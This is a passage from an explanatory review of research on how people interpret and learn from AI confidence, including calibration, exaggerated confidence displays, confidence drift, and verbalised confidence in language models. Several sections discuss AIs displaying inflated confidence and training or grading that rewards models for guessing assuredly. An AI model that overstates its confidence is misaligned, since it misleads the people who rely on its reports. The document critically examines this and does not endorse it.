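| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

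People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right ones. They had learned which of its answers to doubt rather than becoming suspicious of all of them.

The reversed pattern was much harder. In the group that saw it, 44% of people still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

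### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers model each person as translating the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and the slope w is how strongly they respond to differences in the AI's confidence. Someone who takes the AI's confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. A slope of 0 means they ignore the AI's confidence, and a negative slope means they trust the AI less when it is more confident.

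After each trial, the person compares the outcome g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with what they expected. The prediction error is δ = g − v, and it changes both numbers:

new b = b + α × δ

new w = w + α′ × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α (for trust) and α′ (for slope) set the size of each adjustment, and they differ for right and wrong answers. People with the overconfident AI adjusted their trust faster after a wrong answer (α = 0.46) than after a right one (α = 0.29). They adjusted their slope much faster after a right answer (α′ = 0.55) than after a wrong one (α′ = 0.05).

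A typical person in that group starts with b = 0.62 and w = 0.60. The AI gives an answer with 60% confidence, which is 0.41 in log-odds. The person's log-odds are therefore 0.62 + 0.60 × 0.41 = 0.86, meaning they think the AI has a 70% chance of being right. The AI is wrong, so δ = −0.70. Trust (b) falls by 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.32, while the slope (w) hardly moves. On the next trial, the AI is 90% confident and right. The person gave it an 83% chance of being right, so the error is only 0.17, but the log-odds of 90% are large (2.2) and the slope rises by 0.55 × 0.17 × 2.2 = 0.21.

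| | Trust b | Slope w | Perceived accuracy of a "60%" | Perceived accuracy of a "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.62 | 0.60 | 70% | 87% |
| After a wrong answer at 60% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 63% | 83% |
| After a right answer at 90% | 0.35 | 0.79 | 66% | 89% |

Two trials widened the gap between a "60%" and a "90%" from 17 points to 23. By the fiftieth trial, people in this group had an average trust of −1.9 and a slope of about 2.8, so they expected the AI to be wrong whenever its confidence was below about 66%. The ideal cut-off was about 73%.

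The model also helps explain who failed with the reversed AI. Learners ended with a slope of −2.15 and non-learners with a slope of 0.01, so non-learners had stopped believing the AI's confidence but never began to interpret it in reverse. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted their slope about 30 times as fast as non-learners did.

### How far this learning carries over

Li and Steyvers made the pattern very easy to learn. Their settings give the AI an AUC above 0.99, and someone who knew the pattern perfectly would have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Cacioli's best language model had an AUC of 0.81. If an AI with that AUC were right half the time, as Li and Steyvers's was, someone who knew the pattern perfectly would judge only 73% of its answers correctly. About a quarter of outcomes would then contradict the rule the person was trying to learn, so learning it would probably take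 far more than 50 trials.

People also got immediate feedback, and without it they may learn nothing. Jones and colleagues had people discuss four questions with an AI that was either always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, the AI defended a wrong answer when participants had been very sure of the right one. When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the AI that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. When they weren't told, 38% gave in to the first and 48% to the second, which was not a reliable difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet they followed it just as much. Noticing that an adviser is often wrong should be easier than working out what its "70%" means.

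The people with 67% in that experiment had learned what the evidence supported, and what they learned led them to abandon a correct answer. People who know an adviser's overall accuracy can still be misled by its rare mistakes, so a confidence signal for the individual case would be useful.

Third, unlike ordinary users, Li and Steyvers's participants had no answer of their own. A doctor has to compare the AI's chance of being right with hers, and tends to favour her own view. In Li and colleagues' study, participants did have their own answers, and a warning plus ten practice trials with feedback barely improved their final accuracy. Ten trials may have been too few for people to learn how much to correct, and one session of 50 trials can't show whether they would remember the correction a month later.

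### Making the AI sound surer

The alternative is to adjust the confidence the AI displays and leave people's habits alone. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people often made better decisions when the AI seemed more confident than its accuracy justified.

Participants answered two-option questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They placed a marker on a scale between the two answers, with the middle meaning "unsure". They then saw the AI's marker on the same scale and could move their own. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants this. Participants received no feedback on individual questions.

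People moved their marker only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modelled their behaviour in two stages, first predicting whether a person would respond to the advice at all and then how far they would move. They used this model to search for the display that would lead to the best final answers, among those of the form

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

where A is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With β = 1, an AI that is barely above 50% appears 73% confident, one at 70% appears 86% confident, and one at 90% appears 96% confident. The best β turned out to be large, which suggests that people mostly disregarded advice until its confidence passed some minimum.

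The researchers then randomly showed new participants either the original or the exaggerated confidence, with 50 people on each task. In the United States, final accuracy was higher with exaggerated confidence on nearly all of the four tasks. In Britain, it was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain was statistically reliable when they combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

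The largest gains came where the AI was most accurate. It was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, but only 78% of the other questions. If the researchers told the new participants, as before, that the AI was 80% accurate, they understated its accuracy on paintings and cities, and the exaggeration may have partly corrected for that.

Later results have been less favourable. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one did. A likely reason for the conflict is that the AI's advantage over people differed between the studies. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants got about 64% of the paintings right alone. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI was right in 84% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right, so almost any push towards the AI's answer would help. Li and colleagues' AI was right 70% of the time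 and their participants about 65%, so the same calculation gives only 56%. In that experiment, the AI's moderately confident answers may well have been less accurate than the answers people gave up for them.

### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

Exaggeration changes every number in the same direction. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose a more selective change because they see a different problem with calibration. They prove that even a perfectly calibrated AI can leave a person without a sensible rule that makes the best use of its confidence.

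By a sensible rule they mean one that never reacts to confidence backwards. Suppose the doctor and the AI each state the chance that a shadow is cancer. If the doctor would order a biopsy at 55% from her and 40% from the AI, she should also order one if either number were higher. Here are 80 scans on which that policy fails:

| Doctor's chance of cancer | AI's chance of cancer | Scans | Scans with cancer | Best answer |
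|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | 20 | 1 | No cancer |
| 45% | 60% | 20 | 17 | Cancer |
| 55% | 40% | 20 | 15 | Cancer |
| 55% | 60% | 20 | 7 | No cancer |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Of the 40 scans to which the AI gives 60%, 24 show cancer, and of the 40 to which the doctor gives 55%, 22 do. But when both lean towards cancer, it is usually absent, perhaps because a harmless scar looks suspicious to both of them. The best answers get 64 scans right. To give them, the doctor would have to diagnose cancer when the AI says 40% and withdraw the diagnosis when it says 60%. The best sensible rule is to diagnose cancer unless both numbers are below 50%, and it gets 58 right. (That is still well above the AI's 48 and the doctor's 44, so misalignment limits the gain here without turning it into a loss.)

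The condition that rules out such cases is alignment. Let h be the person's confidence in "yes" and b the AI's. Then for any h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′)

"Yes" must never become less likely when one party's confidence in it rises and the other's doesn't fall. If this always holds, some sensible rule is the best possible rule. If it fails by at most α, some sensible rule comes within 2.5α of the best possible accuracy, so with violations of up to 2 percentage points, that rule is at most 5 points less accurate than the best one.

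An AI's designers can achieve alignment by calibrating its confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, when the doctor says 45%, the display would show 5% instead of 40%, and 85% instead of 60%. When she says 55%, it would show 75% instead of 40%, and 35% instead of 60%. She could then follow the display on every scan and get 64 right. However, the AI would need her confidence before showing its own, and a record of past cases that both had judged. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence drifts towards the AI's, so that record could go out of date.

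Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on data from Vodrahalli and colleagues. Of the four tasks, the AI's confidence was best aligned with people's on the city photographs, which was also the only task where people's final confidence separated the two possible answers better than the AI's did. They advise caution because the tasks differ in many other ways.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the effect of alignment directly in a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and said how likely red was. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. To lower alignment in one group, the researchers showed players too many black cards when the pile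 was redder than the AI's estimate, and too many red ones when it was blacker.

When their first guess was the worse bet, players in two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly aligned group. But the groups had also seen different selections of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole gap. The researchers calculated that the best sensible rule would have been almost equally accurate in all the groups, so the limit in their theorem can't explain much of the gap.

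A fourth group, which gives a cleaner comparison, saw the same kind of biased cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's estimates using data from 302 earlier players. This cut the largest violation of alignment from 20 points to 12. Players chose the better bet about 2 points more often, and the evidence for this improvement was strong only in rounds where their first guess was already right. The benefit shown so far is small, though realigning the AI more thoroughly might increase it.

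Alignment might also make an AI's confidence easier to learn. In the card game, the researchers sorted players' confidence into 4 levels, and the AI's could take about 13 values, giving about 52 combinations. Without alignment, a player would have to learn the best guess for each combination separately, but alignment reduces this to four cut-offs in the AI's confidence, one for each level of the player's own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves a version of this. Over T decisions, the total loss from not yet knowing the best rule grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T) in the worst case, where H and B are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, the paper's method keeps this loss to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses.

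They ran learning programs on data from the card game and from Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks. Programs that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't, even where alignment was imperfect, except on the income task, where the violations were worst. Whether people would also learn faster is untested, though people's trouble with Li and Steyvers's reversed AI suggests that they start from the same assumption. The proof also requires that the correct answer be revealed whatever the person decides, which doesn't happen in lending, for example, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

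### The case for exaggerated confidence

An argument for deliberately displaying too much confidence needs all of these premises:

1. People give too little weight to an AI's moderately confident advice.
2. They give it more weight when the display shows a higher number.
3. The advice they then accept is right more often than the answers they give up.
4. The effect lasts as they gain experience with the AI.
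5. Better decisions justify showing a number that isn't accurate.

Research on egocentric discounting supports the claim that people give advice too little weight, and several experiments show that they follow advice more when its stated confidence is higher. But these are average effects, and exaggeration misleads anyone who already takes the numbers literally. Suppose a calibrated AI gives 70% confidence in 40 cases and 90% in the other 60. One doctor is right 60% of the time on her own and follows the AI only when its confidence is at least 80%. She gets 78 cases right, 24 of the 40 on her own and 54 of the 60 by following the AI. If the display raises 70% to 85%, she follows the AI in every case and gets 82 right. A second doctor is right 75% of the time on his own and takes the numbers at face value. With the original display, he keeps his own answers in the 40 cases and gets 84 right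 overall. With the exaggerated display, he follows the AI in every case and gets 82.

Vodrahalli and colleagues reply that, with a good enough model of each user, the display could correct that person's errors and would sometimes lower the confidence it shows for the AI. They acknowledge that nobody can model an individual perfectly. A hospital that tried would also need many past decisions from each doctor.

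Li and colleagues found that exaggeration also leads people to accept more of the AI's wrong advice. It can still be defended on the grounds that total accuracy matters most, since people also lose right answers by ignoring good advice. This defence is fair for paintings, where the AI was far better than the participants, but much weaker when the two are close in accuracy or when wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. The designers could give more harmful mistakes more weight when they choose the display, but they would have to know in advance how often the AI will make them.

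A bigger problem for the argument that an AI should exaggerate its confidence is that people can learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers's participants did so within 50 trials, which undoes the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and didn't study how people adapt. Many people never get such feedback, so the effect might last for them. But exaggeration works best where users can't check the AI, and in those settings its designers may not find out either if it has become less accurate. Users who do discover the exaggeration may overreact and distrust the AI's answers too, as Li and colleagues' participants did.

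The last objection is that exaggerating confidence is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and say their method isn't currently suitable for practical use. The best defence is that a number should be judged by the belief it produces. If people treat a stated 90% as roughly 80%, displaying 90% for an answer with an 80% chance of being right gives them an accurate belief. Nizri and colleagues based their prospect-theory correction on this idea.

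This defence only justifies correcting a misperception of probability, but Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their display to improve final answers, whatever users came to believe about the AI. A person may understand 70% correctly and still prefer their own answer because they overestimate their own accuracy. Showing them 85% instead offsets that error by misleading them about the AI. Even Nizri and colleagues' correction uses one average curve for everyone, so it would misinform a doctor who already reads 90% as 90%.

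Showing the doctor how often she and the AI have each been right on similar cases would be more honest, although Zonca and colleagues' participants still favoured their own judgments after learning both accuracies. Human-aligned calibration avoids the objection about honesty because, although it changes the numbers, each one remains true for the cases in which she sees it. For example, when the display shows 85% to a doctor who has said 45%, 85% of such scans do show cancer.

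## How an AI's confidence changes the person's own

A doctor who chooses between her own answer and an AI's compares her confidence with the AI's, so an error in her confidence can do as much harm as an error in the AI's. If working with the AI makes her more confident but no more accurate, she will reject some AI answers she should have accepted, even if the AI's confidence is accurate.

Improving people's opinion of the AI doesn't remove this problem. In a three-task experiment, Biswas and colleagues found that people who felt surer of themselves handed fewer decisions to the AI, even after controlling for how accurate they thought it was. The doctor's confidence is also useful only while it reflects her own evidence. If she has picked it up from the AI, combining her confidence with the AI's counts the AI's evidence twice.

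### Drift towards the AI's confidence

Bang's pairs drifted towards each other's average confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* tested whether people also drift towards the confidence of an AI, which doesn't adjust in return. In the experiment, 270 people saw eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each answer from 51% to 100%. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. People alone were right about 64% of the time.

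The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations (probably two or three percentage points) when the AI was added, and after the AI was removed it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The researchers call this "confidence alignment", which is different from the property that Corvelo Benz and colleagues call alignment.

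People rated their confidence before they saw the AI's response to each question, so they weren't copying its confidence in that answer. They seem to have picked up a general level of confidence from the AI's earlier answers. So even if a doctor gives her judgment before she sees the AI's, the two judgments may not be fully independent.

The drift was similar whether the AI advised, the more confident party's answer was chosen automatically, or people merely watched the AI decide. Feedback weakened the drift. Among people who learned the right answer after every question, the gap after the AI had gone was no longer reliably smaller than at the start. The researchers suggest that feedback instead pulls people's confidence towards their own accuracy.

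For most people, this drift was in the wrong direction. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it took their confidence further from their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer improved their calibration. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but the correlation was close to zero in the second and third rounds (0.06 and 0.03). A drop of that size could be due to chance, though.

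The effect on joint accuracy is probably small. If a person's confidence rises by a few points on every question, their discrimination stays the same, and their choice changes only when their confidence and the AI's were nearly equal.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether people were following the AI. Every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group worked without one. Most people started below 80%, so practice alone could have moved them closer to the AI by making them surer. The researchers point out that some people who started above the AI became less confident, but people who give unusually high ratings in one round tend to give lower ones in the next anyway. Giving different groups AIs with different average confidence would show whether people were following the AI.

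Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found that AI advice had no lasting effect on people's confidence in themselves. They had 300 people plan four events, such as a camping trip, and a randomly chosen half received advice from an AI on the second and third. On the last event, which everyone planned without advice, those who had received it earlier were no more confident in themselves than the others. But this AI did not state its confidence, so people had no figure to shift their own confidence towards.

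Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice raised people's self-confidence on the two events it covered. The evidence is thin, because the two groups' average self-confidence after the task did not differ. The conclusion rests on a slightly weaker link between ratings before and after the task among people who got advice (p = 0.042).

### People who overrate themselves

People who overrate their own answers would be expected to reject too much good advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people who answered logic questions with help from an AI that was right on four out of every six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

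| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

People who overrated themselves followed the AI less and would have done much better by copying it. But He and colleagues formed the groups in a way that exaggerates the differences in accuracy. If two people both expect to get four right, the one who gets two counts as overrating themselves and the one who gets five as underrating themselves. Rejecting good advice also lowers a person's score, so it can cause the overestimate as well as result from it.

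In a study by He and colleagues, about half the participants took a tutorial between two sets of six questions. It gave them four practice questions, with the right answers and explanations of any mistakes. Among the 87 people in this group who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But their accuracy rose only from 46% to 51% if they had overrated themselves, which was not a reliable gain, and fell from 73% to 55% if they had underrated themselves.

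The researchers suspect that the second group became overconfident, or lost trust in the AI after the tutorial showed it making a mistake. Luck could also explain much of the fall, since people who do better than they expected on six questions usually do worse on the next six. Across all participants, the tutorial did not reliably change accuracy.

### Training people to judge their own answers

Knowing your overall score doesn't tell you which of your answers to doubt. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore tried to improve people's confidence in individual answers. They first compared three methods among 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI:

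- One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence.
- Another group could bet up to 10 coins on each answer.
- The third group first practised on 20 questions. They learned after each one whether they had been over- or underconfident, and later saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.

Arguing against oneself and practising with feedback both improved calibration, but betting did not. People found arguing against themselves more demanding. A control group with no help had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs.

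Ma and colleagues then gave 57 people the practice with feedback and compared them with 60 who had none. Both groups worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. When the trained people disagreed with the AI, they went with the more confident of the two more often than the untrained people did. They also rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, accepted about as many of its wrong ones, and were more accurate than the AI alone.

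Twenty practice questions with answers probably just made people better at predicting incomes, so better-calibrated confidence may not have caused this success. The trained group was already 78% accurate before seeing the AI's answers, and seeing them did not reliably improve its accuracy further. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the two groups' final answers were about equally accurate.

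The training also led people to make more errors than untrained people on questions where the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. People who have learned to go with whoever is more confident depend more on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy.

Later work suggests that one training session may not be enough. Ma and colleagues' participants got no feedback once they started working with the AI, and in *As Confidence Aligns*, people's confidence drifted most when they got no feedback. A hospital that trained its doctors this way would probably have to keep showing them their results. Explanations might also help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which people judged themselves more accurately and delegated better when explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from their own.

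### When confidence and accuracy part ways

An AI's help can change people's confidence and their accuracy at different moments. In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles. They saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could revise their own answer and confidence after seeing the AI's answer and again after the explanation.

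| Step | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but did not make them more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy. Although this rise in confidence looks unjustified, it may partly be a delayed response to the earlier gain in accuracy, since people were still about 12 points more accurate than they had been alone. Because confidence was recorded as ratings and not percentages, the results can't show whether people ended up overconfident.

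Explanations can also improve accuracy, perhaps when people can check the reasoning. In another study in the same paper, people answered verbal logic questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the gap is large.

People who classified news with an AI's help became more confident but no more accurate overall. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 after they saw the AI's predictions and explanations, while their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50%. Agreement rose from 68% to 76% where the AI fully matched the reference labels, and fell by the same amount, from 26% to 18%, where the AI fully departed from them.

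People can also become more accurate with an AI's help and still overrate themselves. Koch summarises two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people worked on reasoning problems modelled on a law school admission test. In the first, people with a language model scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Weak performers usually overrate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used the AI. Knowing how skilled someone is then helps less in judging how far to discount their confidence.

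Help from an AI can also make people underconfident. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, gave people diagnostic problems with different amounts of support. People without any support were the best calibrated. Those who left the judgment to the AI became overconfident, but those who also left the remembering to it became underconfident. One possible reason is that people who still handle the facts feel that the conclusion is partly theirs. In a pair, overconfidence would lead people to rely too little on the AI, and underconfidence would lead them to rely on it too much.

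### Counting the same evidence twice

Confidence can also grow because people treat agreement as new evidence. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that when a good adviser largely agrees with someone, that person's estimate barely moves and becomes hardly more accurate, but their confidence rises significantly. Measuring only how far people move towards advice misses this effect. Soll and colleagues warn that such agreement can worsen overconfidence, because people tend to be too confident already.

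How much more confident a person should become depends on where the adviser's opinion came from. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge 100 scans that are as likely to show cancer as not. Each is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence.

- **Independent evidence.** The doctor relies on the patient's history and the AI on the scan, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 49 cases and both are wrong on 9, so they agree on 58. When they agree, they are right 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time.
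- **Shared evidence.** Both rely on the same shadow and interpret it in the same way. They agree on all 100 cases and are right on 70. The AI's agreement adds nothing, and the doctor should remain 70% sure.

A doctor who treats the shared evidence as independent will be 84% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. In real pairs, the evidence is usually only partly shared. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and language models' errors. At that correlation, the doctor and the AI would be right about 77% of the time when they agreed, so agreement would justify only about half of the increase from 70% to 84%.

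Double counting doesn't change the answer the doctor and the AI agree on, so it doesn't immediately harm joint accuracy, but it does when new evidence arrives. Suppose a colleague with independent evidence is 80% sure that they are wrong. If the doctor's and the AI's opinions rest on the same shadow, the odds for their answer are 7 to 3, and the colleague's odds against it are 4 to 1. Combining these odds gives a 63% chance that the colleague is right. A doctor who has counted the shadow twice thinks her own answer has a 58% chance of being right, so she keeps it. She may also decide that she doesn't need to consult a colleague in the first place.

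Consulting several AIs could make this worse. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people became more confident on every task after consulting a panel of three AI advisers, whether or not the advisers looked human. Three matching answers may be weaker evidence than they seem, because language models may share even more errors with each other than with people, as the two models in Shi and colleagues' tests did.

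## Confidence put into words by language models, and training it

A doctor who asks a language model about a patient usually gets a few paragraphs of text and no confidence rating, so she has to judge the model's confidence from phrases such as "this is most likely benign". These phrases help only if they reflect whatever information the model has about its own accuracy, and most models express little of that information in their text.

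### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared four methods on 23 fairly small open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

| Method | What the researchers did | The model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token | The highest of the four, after scaling them to add up to 100% |
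| Repeated answers | Asked the question ten times | The share of the most common answer |
| Stated percentage | Asked for an answer and a percentage | The percentage |
| Phrase | Asked for an answer in words that show how sure the model is | The probability that readers attach to such words |

To turn phrases into numbers, the researchers had about ten native speakers of each language read 80 hedged answers and give the lowest and highest probability each one conveyed. A program then scored new phrases by their similarity to the rated ones.

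Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, phrases and finally stated percentages. On open questions, phrases did slightly better than token probabilities, but both had calibration errors of around 50 points.

The methods disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 55% probability as Australia's capital and "Canberra" 45%. Asked ten times, it will answer Sydney five or six times. But a stated percentage is also generated text, so the model writes whatever number its training has made likely at that point, which may be 95%. Terranova and colleagues found that models favoured multiples of five.

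Token probabilities can mislead too. An open question has many correct wordings, so a low probability may mean only that the phrasing is unusual. A high probability may simply reflect an answer the model reached earlier in its reasoning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons before answering usually settles on an answer along the way, then writes it down with near certainty even if the reasoning was wrong.

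How much confidence a phrase conveys depends on the reader. The lowest and highest probabilities that English speakers gave for a phrase were 23 points apart on average. Hesitant answers conveyed more confidence to native speakers in Italian and Hindi than in English, and assured answers conveyed less in Japanese than in English.

### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are right, and how much of that information reaches readers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities.

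| Model | Questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

By Li and Steyvers's formula, a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 66% of the time reach a joint accuracy of 72% with an AUC of 0.75, and 67% with an AUC of 0.59. Most of the possible gain over the AI alone is lost in conveying the model's confidence to the reader.

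Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be less of a problem in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest contained only the answer and the hedge, in about nine words. Readers' confidence followed the hedge, as it should. It also rose with length, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare hedge. (Both are low because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard to the model's real confidence.)

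Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. They reused their existing ratings, keeping only those where the hedge happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models, though a gap with the models' internal confidence generally remained.

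Better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the hedge to the model's confidence didn't change this. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves accuracy only if the person has a better one, and these people rarely did.

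*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges reduced people's over-reliance on a model's answers. But a model that hedged on every answer would also lead people to reject more of its correct answers.

### How sure the models of 2026 are

Newer models still tend to be overconfident, but to very different degrees. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so they did little to help a user judge which answers were right. The confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. It was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

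Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. After they removed conjectures that were unclear or already settled, 87 remained. The model's stated chances averaged 62%, and it settled nine of the 87, or 10%.

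The model's stated chances were nevertheless useful for choosing which conjectures to work on. It settled 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The stated chances had an AUC of 0.71, although with only nine successes the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. A mathematician could use them to rank the conjectures, but taking them at face value would mean expecting to settle 54 instead of nine.

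Not all models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It graded the models' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.37.

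One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, also scored 0.10. The volunteer was right on 70.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 82.7%. If both had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.21 and Gemini 0.14. The volunteer's confidence therefore added more information than Gemini's, though one person can't represent people in general.

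### Why training favours assured answers

Developers usually train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. They build a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and train the chat model to score well with it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues that also found a bias against hedging in the rating data.

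Steyvers and colleagues suggest another cause that doesn't depend on ratings. Once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it. That explanation can sound confident even if the model was almost as likely to give a different answer.

Grading adds to the problem by rewarding guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in exams. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who train or select models by such scores will end up with models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely used benchmarks that grade this way.

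This kind of grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It doesn't directly reward an assured tone, but because it ignores confidence, it also doesn't discourage a model from giving 100% every time.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks. In one version, the test gives a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

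### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward during training instead. Their method works like this:

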